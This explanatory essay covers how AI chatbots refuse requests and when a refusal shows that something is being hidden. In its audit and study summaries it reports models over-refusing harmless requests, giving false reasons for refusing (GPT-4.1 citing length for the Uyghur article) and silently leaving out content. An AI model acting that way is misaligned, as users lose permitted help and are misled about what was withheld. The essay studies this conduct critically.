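# How evasive and uneven refusals by AI systems lead people to suspect concealment

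## Where refusals come from and what the user sees

A refusal is any response in which an AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, does not do what the user asked, whatever the wording or cause. Some refusals give a reason, true or false (explained refusals), and others give none (bare refusals). In partial compliance, the system gives general information but leaves out the part it treats as harmful, with or without telling the user.

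When a chatbot refuses a request without giving a reason, or refuses one request and grants a nearly identical one, users may conclude that someone is hiding something and that the system secretly serves a company or a government. They are sometimes right, but judging when takes some knowledge of what happens to a question before the user sees a response.

### One request and the places where it can stop

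*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, an auditing system that regularly sends Wikipedia articles on social issues to models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. It asks the models to return each article word for word and records which requests they refuse. The study made some 3,000 of these requests, including one for the English article "Persecution of Uyghurs in China". The articles are encyclopedic and already public, so safety rules should rarely block them, but refusal rates in September 2025 ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the system.

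The first place the student's request can fail is the model itself. A large language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a list of candidates. Its developer shapes those choices through training, first with examples of good answers and then with rewards for better ones. Refusing is one of the habits this training produces. The developer controls it only indirectly, as a teacher controls what a class learns from a lesson. A refusal is usually a short apology ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") or, more and more often, a paragraph that includes a reason.

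The system prompt is standing text that a developer or operator gives the model before the user's first message. An operator is a business or other body that builds a product on a developer's model, such as a shop with a customer-service chatbot. (OpenAI's documents call operators "developers".) OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. Root rules come from the document itself, and nobody can override them. System rules come next; only OpenAI can set them, and they can vary with the product or the user's age. The operator's instructions rank third and the user's fourth. OpenAI rewrote much of the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

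If the shop has told the model to discuss only orders and deliveries, the student will get a polite line about what the assistant can help with, in the same voice as everything else the chatbot writes. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not be aware of system or operator messages, and that operators may not know what OpenAI's own system messages contain. It still gives operators wide latitude, reasoning that those who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. That reasoning is weaker when users cannot tell who imposed a restriction. In its consumer products, OpenAI commits to being open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, including significant changes it makes because of local law. It encourages operators to do the same but does not require it.

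Even if the model writes the article, an output filter, which is software outside the model that blocks or cuts off its text, may stop it. OpenAI offers one such tool, the moderation endpoint, which scores text for violence, sexual content, self-harm and similar categories. Citing earlier research, Dai and colleagues describe ChatGPT's website as running both the user's prompt and the model's reply through this tool. The endpoint flagged 2.4% of their Wikipedia articles, 81.5% of those for violence. One flagged biographical passage about Joe Biden's family described the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter. The operator controls the filter, and the user often sees only an error code, a blank or an answer that breaks off, as happened in 2024 when ChatGPT's replies stopped at the name "David Mayer".

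A legal block doesn't come with a distinct message, because a state sets the requirement and a company carries it out through training, a system prompt or a filter. China requires AI companies to make generated content reflect "core socialist values". DeepSeek's model refused about 31% of the articles on topics that are sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5. When it refused in English, it might write that the matter was "beyond my current scope", but in Chinese it tended to return an error code. Fear of liability can also cause refusals, without any order from a state. GPT-5 declined to repeat the article on the "Weinstein effect", saying that its allegations about real people could be defamatory.

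Finally, some refusals come from technical failures, such as a server timing out or a tool failing to load. In ChatGPT, a conversation can also grow too long for the model to process, and the software then drops part of it, possibly without the user's knowledge. If the dropped part includes the opening of the article, a student who asks about it may be told that no such text exists.

### The same words for different causes

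Refusals are not labeled with these causes. When DeepSeek blocked a request in the AI Watchman audit, it returned the message "Content Exists Risk" with code 400 and a tag marking the request as invalid, although the researchers had formatted it correctly. Web software ordinarily returns code 400 for a malformed request, so a block on content looked like the sender's mistake. GPT-5 also returned code 400 for some refusals. Its message did give a reason, mentioning limited access "for safety reasons", but OpenAI's documentation did not list the code. Only programmers see such messages directly. Everyone else sees what the operator's app displays, which may be only a notice that something went wrong.

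When a system refuses in words, the most useful distinction is between being unable to answer and being unwilling to. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals this way. Its "cannot" category covers requests that need an ability the model lacks, such as handling images, or knowledge of events after its training data ends, while "should not" covers requests that would, for example, be illegal to carry out. Refusals in the second category divide further into those that cite a rule the model must follow and those that condemn the request as harmful in itself.

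Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, measured how often models offer each kind of reason. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the 3,200 responses. The models complied fully or in part 21% of the time, and in 2% of cases a safety filter blocked the request and returned only an error. Of the refusals, 70% cited the wrongness or harmfulness of the request, 23% gave no reason, and the remaining 7% or so cited the model's limits or its developer's rules. The high share of moral reasons is unsurprising because the prompts were harmful by design, but it means that users are rarely told whose rule is behind a refusal, even when the rule is a company's. The categories also record only the reason the model wrote, which may not be why it refused.

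The AI Watchman audit shows how much the reason a user sees can differ from the cause of a refusal. When GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the Uyghur article in August 2025, its reply described the text as sensitive but gave length and complexity as the reason that repeating it was "not practical". The article is longer than about 97% of the set, but that reason does not fit the model's record, since GPT-4.1 had repeated longer articles in more than 380 instances. About 70% of its refusals cited length, and when the researchers shortened the texts and tried again, it still refused some of them, again citing length.

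Some evidence suggests that "cannot" and "should not" are also close together inside the models. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something unanswerable (such as a fictional person's phone number), one asked for something sensitive about a real target, and the other two were near-copies that a model could safely answer. For each kind of refusal, the researchers calculated a "refusal direction", which is the average difference in internal activity between the refused prompts and their answerable twins. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the two directions scored between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models at the network layer where they were most similar.

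A simple classifier that had learned to spot safety refusals also picked out refusals from ignorance with 80% to 86% accuracy. In the other direction it managed only 58% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Features specific to one kind of refusal showed up mainly in the upper layers, and Son and colleagues describe the process as committing to refuse first and specifying the grounds afterwards. They worked mostly with small open models of seven to nine billion parameters, three of them retrained for the purpose, so the result may not carry over to commercial chatbots. It would help to explain why the two kinds of refusal read so much alike. (How far a model can report its own reasons is a harder matter.)

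### Refusals that nobody decided on

An AI system can refuse a request without anyone having decided to withhold the information. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example from o3, one of the company's earlier models. o3 received two requests for the same electrical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The second began with a question about how to light the charge, and o3 refused it in one line. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge requests by their apparent intent, and the two wordings suggested different intents. Presumably no one at the company wanted o3 to give the information under one wording and refuse it under another.

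Researchers call it over-refusal when this habit catches harmless requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as denying a query that sounds harmful but is benign. A question about how to "kill" a computer process can trigger it. Over-refusal happens because a developer that pushes hard against harmful answers will usually lose some good ones too. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that when a model over-refuses, words that would begin a real answer are still on its list of candidates, but the model doesn't pick them. Changing how those candidates were weighted, with no retraining, cut refusals of harmless queries by about 10% on average and left refusals of malicious ones almost unchanged.

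When a request is close to the limit of what a model will accept, its refusals can look random. Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the Wikipedia article "Anti-abortion movements" 100 times, and it refused 75 times. It refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and "Skilled worker" never. They suspect that the first article is close to a boundary that the model draws inconsistently. But they also concluded that refusals of abortion-related text had probably increased in early September 2025, and OpenAI had announced no change of policy. An unannounced decision and an accident of training can produce much the same refusals, and a user who asks only once can't see either the inconsistency or the increase.

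In *sharing the latest model spec* (February 2025), OpenAI presented a version of the document meant to cover every reason it intends its models to refuse. By its own account, any other refusal is unintended. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI conceded that its models did not yet fully follow the document, and a year later it said the same of the new version, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The published rules therefore show what OpenAI wants withheld, but they are a poor guide to why a model withheld a particular answer.

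### From flat refusals to safe completions

Developers have known for some time that flat refusals serve people badly. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. OpenAI's version is the safe completion, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in August 2025 and the company built into GPT-5. This method focuses on whether the answer would be harmful rather than whether the request is.

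Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to pick one of three modes: a full answer when the request is harmless, high-level guidance when the subject is restricted but not forbidden, and a polite refusal with a brief reason and an alternative when nothing safe would meet the request. In the second stage each answer earns a reward,

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Because the scores multiply, either one can sink the answer. Detailed instructions for a weapon might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and earn nothing. A one-line apology is perfectly safe but close to useless, so it earns almost nothing either. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous steps might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6 (the figures are only illustrative). Under this rule the flat refusal stops being the safe bet.

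The new safety training seems to achieve its aims. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 85% for o3. They judged the new model's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's more helpful in 32%. In an experiment that changed only the safety training, there was also a large gain in helpfulness, while safety stayed about the same.

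The gain is less clear for a user trying to work out what is missing. The reward counts a transparent, well-reasoned refusal as a form of help, but the description of the middle mode calls for high-level guidance without mentioning that the user should be told detail is absent. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5 does tell the user, listing the kinds of figures it will not supply. Dai and colleagues found other cases in which the models offered a summary or a shortened text without openly refusing. They call such strategies deceptive, and they left these cases out of their refusal rates. The fall from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5 therefore covers only open refusals, and some of it may come from models withholding content without saying so.

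Practice at the end of 2026 is mixed. The Model Spec that OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes honesty and transparency one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model knows and does. Anthropic had reported in February 2025 that it preferred responses that were both within policy and more helpful. Bare refusals still persist, as the 23% in the study by Li and colleagues shows.

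The student sees an apology instead of an article. A company, a government or the shop that runs the chatbot may have chosen that outcome, or nobody may have chosen it. What can a user reasonably infer from a non-answer?

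## What makes a refusal evasive

What a user can infer from a non-answer depends first on whether the user can tell that it is one. The philosopher H. P. Grice drew this distinction for human conversation. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that conversation is usually cooperative and that people expect one another to contribute what its purpose requires. Grice called this the Cooperative Principle and divided it into maxims: give as much information as the exchange needs, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Listeners routinely rely on these maxims. For example, if a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the driver assumes that it may well be open, because otherwise the remark would be irrelevant.

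A speaker who withholds a fact can fall short of Grice's conversational maxims openly or quietly. If he opts out, he makes it plain that he is unwilling to cooperate, as in Grice's example "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed". The listener learns nothing about the matter, but she knows not to interpret his words as if he were cooperating. If he withholds the same fact by quietly violating a maxim, she goes on assuming that he is cooperating, so he is liable to mislead her.

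### Two questions to ask of any refusal

Grice's contrast shows whether a speaker is open about withholding something, but not whether he is honest about the reason. With AI systems the reason matters a great deal, since a company's rule, a state's demand and a server fault can all produce the same apology. The two questions to ask of a refusal are therefore whether the reply makes clear that the system is withholding something and whether it gives the true reason.

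A refusal is evasive if a user who takes the reply at face value, including what its wording ordinarily implies, would falsely believe that the system held nothing back, or would form a false belief about what stopped it from answering. Openly leaving something out is not evasive by itself. The definition doesn't require intent, because a trained model can mislead people without anyone having planned it.

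| Kind of refusal | Does it admit the withholding? | Does it say truly why? | Evasive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained refusal with a true reason | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bare refusal | Yes | It gives no reason | No, but it tells the user little |
| Pretext | Yes | No, the reason is false | Yes |
| Feigned inability | No, it implies that there is nothing to withhold | No | Yes |
| Deflection | Only if the change of subject is obvious | It gives no reason | Usually |
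| Silent partial compliance | No | It gives no reason | Yes |
| Error message for a blocked request | Rarely | No, if it suggests a technical fault | Usually |

A bare refusal such as "I can't help with that" is a borderline case because it openly declines but gives no reason. Users may also misunderstand the word "can't". When Li and colleagues sorted chatbot refusals by the reason given, they told their coders to ignore phrases such as "As an AI", so "As an AI, I cannot fulfill this request" counted as giving no reason. That rule is sensible for coders, but some users will surely think the sentence means the system is unable to help. Asking "why not?" is a useful test. The refusal was merely bare if the system answers truthfully or admits that it won't explain, but the system has started to evade if it changes the subject.

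A pretext and feigned inability both involve a false reason, but feigned inability hides more. When a system cites safety but the real cause is a commercial rule, the user still learns that an answer exists and that the system won't give it. A system that falsely claims to have no information also hides the fact that it is refusing. GPT-4.1 did something somewhere between the two when it cited the length of the Uyghur article, even though it had repeated longer articles hundreds of times.

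Some deflections are easier to notice than others. Grice imagines a genteel tea party at which one guest calls a woman an old bag. After an appalled silence, another guest remarks on the delightful summer weather. The reply is so blatantly irrelevant that everyone present understands it as a refusal to discuss the remark. Users would recognize a chatbot's refusal almost as easily if it responded to a question about a banned protest by praising the weather. They might not recognize it if the chatbot responded with three fluent paragraphs on the history of the city where the protest took place.

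Omissions work in a similar way. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only good English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, but only because he knows that the teacher has more to say and that the job requires it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a drug's side effects and receives six of the nine doesn't know that three are missing. The list looks complete, and under the maxim about giving enough information, the user has reason to treat it as complete.

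Like the AI Watchman audit, other studies of refusal often don't count this kind of withholding. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) distinguishes "hard" censorship, meaning explicit refusals on politically sensitive subjects, from "soft" censorship, such as omission through selective framing, and covers only the hard kind. This is understandable, since explicit refusals are far easier to count than omissions.

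Error messages are harder to judge because some of them are true. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of refusals on political topics, divides explicit refusals into three types. Error refusals are failures that the software reports, canned refusals repeat the same text in reply to clearly different prompts, and generated refusals are everything else. The study assumes that error and canned refusals come from a moderation rule triggered by the prompt or the reply, and that generated refusals come from the model's training and may therefore vary at random. If that's right, a notice that "something went wrong" could be an evasive response to a blocked request or an honest report of a server crash, and the user can't tell which from the notice.

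An AI system can also give a false reason for refusing without anyone having chosen it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports experiments with 11 refusal directions, the patterns of internal activity described earlier. For each direction, the researchers took 25 harmful prompts that the model already refused, pushed the model's activity along that direction, and had another language model classify the wording of the resulting refusals. For two example prompts, every direction produced a refusal, but the styles differed systematically. One of the five categories of wording was an appeal to the model's own nature or inability to act. A model's internal state can therefore affect how it words a refusal of the same request. This is one reason not to treat a false excuse as proof of a plan to deceive, even though the excuse still misleads the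 user.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot with a confidential instruction not to discuss a pending merger. (As noted earlier, OpenAI gives operators wide latitude to restrict what a chatbot discusses.) A customer asks whether the merger is going ahead. The chatbot can't state the rule without revealing the merger, but it can still refuse without being evasive. If it says "I can't discuss the bank's corporate plans, and I can't go into the reasons", it makes clear that it is withholding both the answer and the explanation. "I have no special instructions on this subject" would be evasive, and so would "I have no information about that" if the instruction described the merger. The honest reply may, however, make the customer start to wonder about a merger.

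A speaker who can't answer because he honestly doesn't know is also refusing, but he has nothing to hide. In Grice's example, a traveller asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France", which is less informative than the traveller needs. The traveller assumes that the speaker would have named the town if he could, and concludes that he doesn't know it. If that is right, the speaker has been as helpful as he honestly could be, because naming a town would have meant guessing. If he does know the town, the same answer is a deception. The sentence alone can't show which is true, so the traveller needs other evidence, such as the speaker naming the town to somebody else the next day. A model may also give a wrong account of its own abilities, such as that it cannot open a file when it can. This is an error, and if no rule is behind it, the system isn't withholding anything.

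The line "I do not provide political commentary" is harder to classify. It is an open refusal with something like a reason, but whether the reason is true depends on what the user asked and how the system handles other requests. If the user asked for an opinion on a tax bill, and the system declines to give opinions on any bill, the line is an honest, explained refusal. If the user asked how a senator voted, the reason is a pretext, because the vote is a matter of record. It is also a pretext if the system comments freely on one party and cites the rule only when asked about the other, although a user who has seen only one reply can't tell.

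Even a truthful refusal can leave out who made the rule and why. That omission alone doesn't make it evasive. Few explanations are complete, and a shop assistant who says "we don't give refunds on sale items" has not deceived anyone by failing to name the manager. The omission becomes evasive when the wording points to the wrong source, for example when a system presents a government's requirement as its own modest view of what it is good at. Roundabout replies are not always evasive either. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) points out that questions often carry loaded assumptions, and that hedging or correcting them can be cooperative.

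### How openly chatbots refuse

The study by Li and colleagues is the best available evidence on how openly chatbots refuse harmful requests. Most of the refusals gave an ethical reason, while only 6% cited the system's policy and 1% cited incapacity. The researchers also found that 90% of the refusals were explicit, meaning that they contained a phrase such as "I can't help with that" and readers didn't have to infer the refusal.

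Chatbots rarely disguise their refusals of plainly harmful requests. Even the 10% of refusals classed as implicit are not all evasive. The codebook classes a reply as implicit if it expresses reluctance or constraint without directly negating the request, and one of its examples is the candid "My guidelines won't allow me to do it". The 10% presumably also includes some real deflections, but the published shares don't separate them.

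Models differed widely in the reasons they gave. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Two versions of Llama 3.1, an older Meta model, also mostly refused without giving a reason. Refusals without reasons may therefore be partly a result of older, cruder safety training, as Li and colleagues suggest.

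Li and colleagues distinguish ethical reasons for refusing from policy reasons by where they place responsibility. "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that" attributes the refusal to an outside authority, whereas "promoting violence is unethical" presents the judgment as the model's own and puts the fault in the request. Zappavigna's (2025) linguistic analysis of chatbot refusals, *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found something similar. The refusals open with an apology and then advise users about what is "important" and what is "not appropriate". In Li and colleagues' data, OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer.

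A moralizing refusal isn't necessarily evasive. If a developer forbids instructions for poisoning people because poisoning people is wrong, then the moral reason is the true one, and naming the company would add little. But the same language would be a pretext if the real reason were fear of a lawsuit. Both cases look the same in Li and colleagues' counts. The counts may also miss some mentions of policy, because when a reply gave several reasons, the coders recorded only the one closest to the words of refusal.

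The choice of prompts matters more for the question of concealment. The researchers kept only prompts that a safety classifier had labeled unsafe, which would exclude innocent but politically awkward questions, such as those about a company's lobbying or a government's treatment of a minority. A developer has no reason to disguise a refusal to give bomb instructions, and may well be proud of it. The temptation to evade should be strongest where an open refusal would itself embarrass someone, and the 90% figure doesn't cover those cases. Li and colleagues also set aside error messages from safety filters and the 4% of responses that complied in part, where any silent omissions would be. They call such an error message "maximally bare", but by the definition above it can be worse than that if the user takes it for a malfunction.

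De Keulenaar (2025), in *LLMs and the generation of moderate speech*, put 526 of the most controversial questions from Reddit forums to eight models and studied both outright refusals and softer rhetorical strategies, including one the paper calls "defusal". Researchers also study evasion by people, using a large collection of White House interviews to train software to recognize it. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes one entry in a competition based on that collection, reports that 59% of the training answers are ambivalent and only 10% are open non-replies. The ambivalent group includes vague answers, partial answers and changes of subject, but also answers that give the information indirectly. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes another entry, cites earlier research in which politicians gave clear answers to only 39% to 46% of questions in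 televised interviews.

Politicians mostly avoid saying no, while chatbots mostly refuse harmful requests outright. This does not show that chatbots are more candid, because the questions the two groups face are so different. The competition's categories also count a claim of ignorance as an open non-reply even if the claim is false.

### When people notice

Quiet evasion can work because people don't always notice it. In the first experiment in *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011), 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. Some heard the moderator ask about health care and others heard a question about illegal drug use, but the speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care. Viewers then picked the moderator's question from four options. The correct question was chosen by 85% of those who heard the health care question but only 45% of those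 who heard the drug question. Another 40% of the drug question group thought the moderator had asked about health care.

Rogers and Norton argue that this happens because people watching a stranger speak attend mainly to whether they like and trust him, and only secondarily to whether his answers are relevant. The results fit that explanation. Among viewers who saw the dodge, 25% of those told to attend to their feelings about the speakers identified the question, which is what guessing would produce. The figure was 39% for those given no instructions and 69% for those told to check whether the speakers answered their questions.

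The second experiment measured what a dodge costs. Its 243 participants rated the speaker from 1 to 6 on trust, liking, honesty and capability, and the researchers averaged the scores:

| Question the moderator asked | Listeners who recalled it | Average rating of the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Health care (the speaker answers it) | 82% | 3.46 |
| Illegal drugs (a similar topic) | 54% | 3.28 |
| The War on Terror (a remote topic) | 70% | 2.75 |

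The gap between 3.46 and 3.28 is small enough to be chance. Dodging to a similar topic had no measurable effect on the speaker's ratings, while dodging from terrorism to health care lowered them considerably. Listeners in that second group who remembered the question tended to rate him lower (a correlation of −0.49). This is the main evidence that evasion reduces trust when people notice it.

However, about half the listeners in the drugs group also remembered the question, and their ratings were no lower than those of listeners who had forgotten it. Perhaps they didn't notice that the speaker had failed to answer it, or perhaps people forgive an answer to a similar question. Noticing an evasion seems to lower ratings mainly when the evasion is glaring. In a third experiment, a speaker who answered the right question but stumbled, with pauses and "um"s, scored 2.78, against 3.24 for one who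 fluently answered the wrong question. This suggests that people may not reward candour over a fluent evasion, which is a particular concern with chatbots because they are almost always fluent.

In a fourth experiment, keeping the text of the question on screen during the answer raised the share of viewers who could identify the question after a dodge from 39% to 88%. Chat programs usually show the user's question just above the reply, so chatbot users may notice a change of subject more often than television viewers do. They also have the advantage of having asked the question themselves.

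But asking the question yourself protects you less than it might seem. *The Economic and Interpersonal Consequences of Deflecting Direct Questions* (Bitterly and Schweitzer, 2020) reports eight experiments on answering a question with another question, a narrower sense of "deflection" than the one used so far. In one design, which the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2022) describes, participants sold a painting and knew they could charge more if the buyer already owned a piece from the same collection. When they asked whether the buyer owned one, the buyer followed a script and told the truth, declined to say, told a lie that the seller later discovered, or replied, "How much do you want for this piece?"

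In experiments by Bitterly and Schweitzer, buyers who answered sellers' questions honestly won trust but paid more. Buyers who openly declined to answer paid less than honest buyers but were trusted and liked less. Those who deflected by asking a question in return also paid less than honest buyers, and they were liked and trusted more than those who declined. Liars got the best price, but sellers who discovered the lie trusted them much less than they trusted deflectors. Bitterly and Schweitzer found that people judge a reply by the motive they read into it, and a question in return looks like curiosity. An earlier summary of the research by Bitterly and Schweitzer (2017) notes the paradox that deflection relies on the norm it breaks, the expectation that people answer direct questions. Bitterly told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that most people never returned to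 their original question after a deflection, even when they could have earned money by doing so.

An open refusal, then, does its damage immediately, while a quiet evasion damages trust mainly when someone notices it. Neither set of experiments involved a chatbot. A buyer deflects one seller once, but a chatbot may give the same evasive reply to thousands of people, who can save it, compare it with other replies and publish it, so someone is much more likely to notice. Silent partial compliance is the exception, at least for the individual user. The answer is on topic but incomplete, so even with the question on the screen, a user would have to know the missing part already to notice its absence.

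Li and colleagues cite studies in which users find brief denials more frustrating than informative or redirecting replies. A developer that relied only on such ratings could end up favouring refusals that users don't recognize as refusals. Those users would keep trusting the system, wrongly believing it had told them everything it could.

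## When silence is evidence that something is hidden

A user who recognizes a refusal may go on to ask who is behind it. Suppose she asks a chatbot about a lawsuit against the company that made it, and it replies "I can't help with that". She concludes that the chatbot protects the company at her expense. Set out in full, her argument has five steps:

1. The system had an answer.
2. It withheld that answer.
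3. Somebody chose that it should.
4. The choice served that party's interests.
5. So the system serves that party.

Any of these steps can fail. If the lawsuit began after the model's training data ends, and the chatbot can't search the web, it may have no answer. Or a server may have timed out before the answer arrived. The refusal may also be a side effect of training. A model trained to be careful with accusations against real people and companies may decline questions about lawsuits in general, including those against its maker's rivals.

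Even a deliberate rule may not be there to benefit the company. A ban on repeating unproven accusations mainly protects the people accused, and a company that obeys a censorship law may lose customers by doing so. Even when a rule does favour the company on one subject, it is weak evidence about how its AI handles other subjects, just as a shop assistant who won't discuss the shop's profits may still give honest advice about shoes.

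The doubts about each step also compound, so someone can find every step convincing and still have a conclusion that is probably false. If each of five steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 33% likely (0.8⁵).

Sometimes the argument is strong. In the AI Watchman audit, Dai and colleagues included the full text of each article in the request, so DeepSeek's model certainly had the words it refused to repeat. It refused articles on topics sensitive in China far more often than GPT-5 did, and server problems can't easily explain such a wide gap. China's content rules explain both who chose to withhold the material and what interest that choice served. A user has good reason to suspect political censorship in this case, although a refusal on Chinese politics is still weak evidence about the model's advice on, say, a tax return.

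### How far one refusal should change a belief

Most cases are less clear than DeepSeek's, and the user has to decide how much weight to give a single refusal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the calculation explicit:

P(concealment | non-answer) = P(non-answer | concealment) × P(concealment) ÷ P(non-answer)

The vertical bar means "given". "Concealment" here means that somebody deliberately arranged for the system to withhold the answer. This definition covers only the first three steps of the user's argument.

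Suppose that deliberate concealment affects 2% of questions like hers, or 20 in every 1,000. (All the figures here are illustrative.) If concealment produces a non-answer 90% of the time, those 20 questions yield 18 non-answers. If accidents and overcautious training produce non-answers to 5% of the other 980 questions, they yield 49 more. Concealment is then involved in 18 of the 67 non-answers, so getting a non-answer raises the probability of concealment from 2% to about 27%. If she concluded that something was being hidden, she would still be wrong almost three times out of four.

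Now suppose the chatbot refuses half of all questions on such topics anyway. The 980 innocent questions then produce 490 non-answers, and the probability of concealment is 18 out of 508, or about 3.5%. She sees the same refusal, word for word, but it is now almost no evidence of concealment.

The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio: how likely a non-answer is if there is concealment, divided by how likely it is if there isn't. That ratio is 18 in the first case (90% over 5%) and 1.8 in the second (90% over 50%). The starting probability matters as much:

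| Probability of concealment beforehand | After a non-answer, if innocent refusals are rare (5%) | After a non-answer, if innocent refusals are common (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 64% |

The bottom row might apply to a chatbot from a country with published censorship rules, when it is asked about a topic those rules cover. Two people who see the same refusal can therefore reasonably reach very different conclusions if they started with different evidence.

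A user who gets one refusal usually doesn't know how common innocent refusals are, and the rate varies enormously by topic. In the audit, GPT-4.1 repeated nearly all of the Wikipedia articles but refused "History of abortion" every time. Asking again also adds less than it seems to, because if a quirk of training makes a model refuse a question every time, ten refusals are no better evidence of concealment than one. The user would learn more by asking a different question or trying a different system.

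The 90% figure may also be too high. A system with something to hide could lie instead of refusing, and a refusal is a poor way to keep a secret because it draws attention to the subject. If half of the refusals in concealment cases were false answers instead, the figure would fall to 45% and the user's 27% to about 16%.

Bayes' rule also implies that if a refusal raises the probability of concealment, a full answer must lower it. If the system refuses 5% of the time when nothing is hidden, a full answer lowers that probability from 2% to about 0.2%. Someone who treats a refusal as proof of a cover-up and an answer as a way of hiding it is no longer weighing the evidence.

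### Why a silent seller looks guilty

Economists have a much stronger version of the inference from silence, in which the listener should assume the worst. It comes from research on whether the law needs to make sellers reveal what they know about their goods. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. A box can hold from zero to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and buyers know that he knows. He can't lie, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards, but he can leave the box unlabelled or write something vague, such as "at least three apples".

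If the box has no label, a buyer can infer that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. Likewise, "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers take every vague statement to mean the lowest number it allows, so the seller does best to state the true number. This holds even if he has no competitors and will never see his customers again, and Grossman concludes that such a seller cannot mislead rational buyers by staying silent.

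Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product but cannot falsify them. The buyer's best approach is "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman leaves out is very unfavourable. Faced with such a buyer, the salesman reveals everything.

In one variation, the buyer has time for only a few facts, so the salesman picks the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest fact he heard. Someone who asks a chatbot for a short account of its maker's safety record could read the answer the same way, if she has reason to think that the company influenced the selection. If the company didn't influence it, she can infer little from the omissions.

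The argument depends on strong assumptions, and chatbots violate most of them. It assumes the apple buyer knows that the seller has counted, and that the seller can't lie and can speak at no expense. A user often can't tell whether a chatbot has an answer. The chatbot can also say false things, usually without penalty, and its answer might help somebody build a weapon or expose its developer to a lawsuit. Milgrom says explicitly that the buyer must be able to detect withholding, which in effect means being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". The article mentions the case where the buyer can't do this as a promising one to model, but doesn't model it.

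The assumptions fit a company better than they fit its chatbot. A chatbot's statement that it has no hidden instructions proves nothing, but a company could show outside examiners the instructions it gives the model. If it could do this cheaply and safely, and knew that the result would be reassuring, its failure to do so would be a bit like the unlabelled box. (Trade secrets and security give companies other reasons to keep system prompts private, so the failure wouldn't settle the matter.)

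### When silence has innocent causes

Real companies don't disclose everything, and economists soon began to ask why. An obvious reason is that disclosing some information would cost a firm money. It is harder to explain why managers might withhold information that wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings, such as a forecast of this year's profit. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories. In the more influential one, investors don't know whether the manager has any information to disclose.

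Grossman's apples show how much this matters. Suppose that one seller in four has never counted his apples and can't prove that he hasn't, and that every number from zero to 100 is equally likely. Buyers can no longer conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because the seller may not know what it holds, and uncounted boxes hold 50 apples on average. A seller who has counted ten apples can now keep quiet and pass for someone who hasn't counted.

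The price of an unlabelled box settles at the value of about 33 apples. Sellers who have counted more than that label their boxes to get a better price, and sellers who have counted fewer keep quiet. Half of the unlabelled boxes then come from sellers who never counted, and these hold 50 apples on average. The other half come from sellers who are hiding a count below 33, and these hold about 17 on average. Unlabelled boxes therefore hold about 33 apples on average, which matches the price. If half of all sellers had never counted, the price would be the value of about 41 apples.

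Silence is still moderately bad news in this version. It lowers the buyer's estimate from 50 to 33, but half the silent sellers are innocent. The ignorant sellers also make the dishonest ones harder to identify. Similarly, a chatbot that often refuses for no good reason makes its deliberate refusals harder to spot, and a developer that reduced accidental refusals would make the remaining ones more informative.

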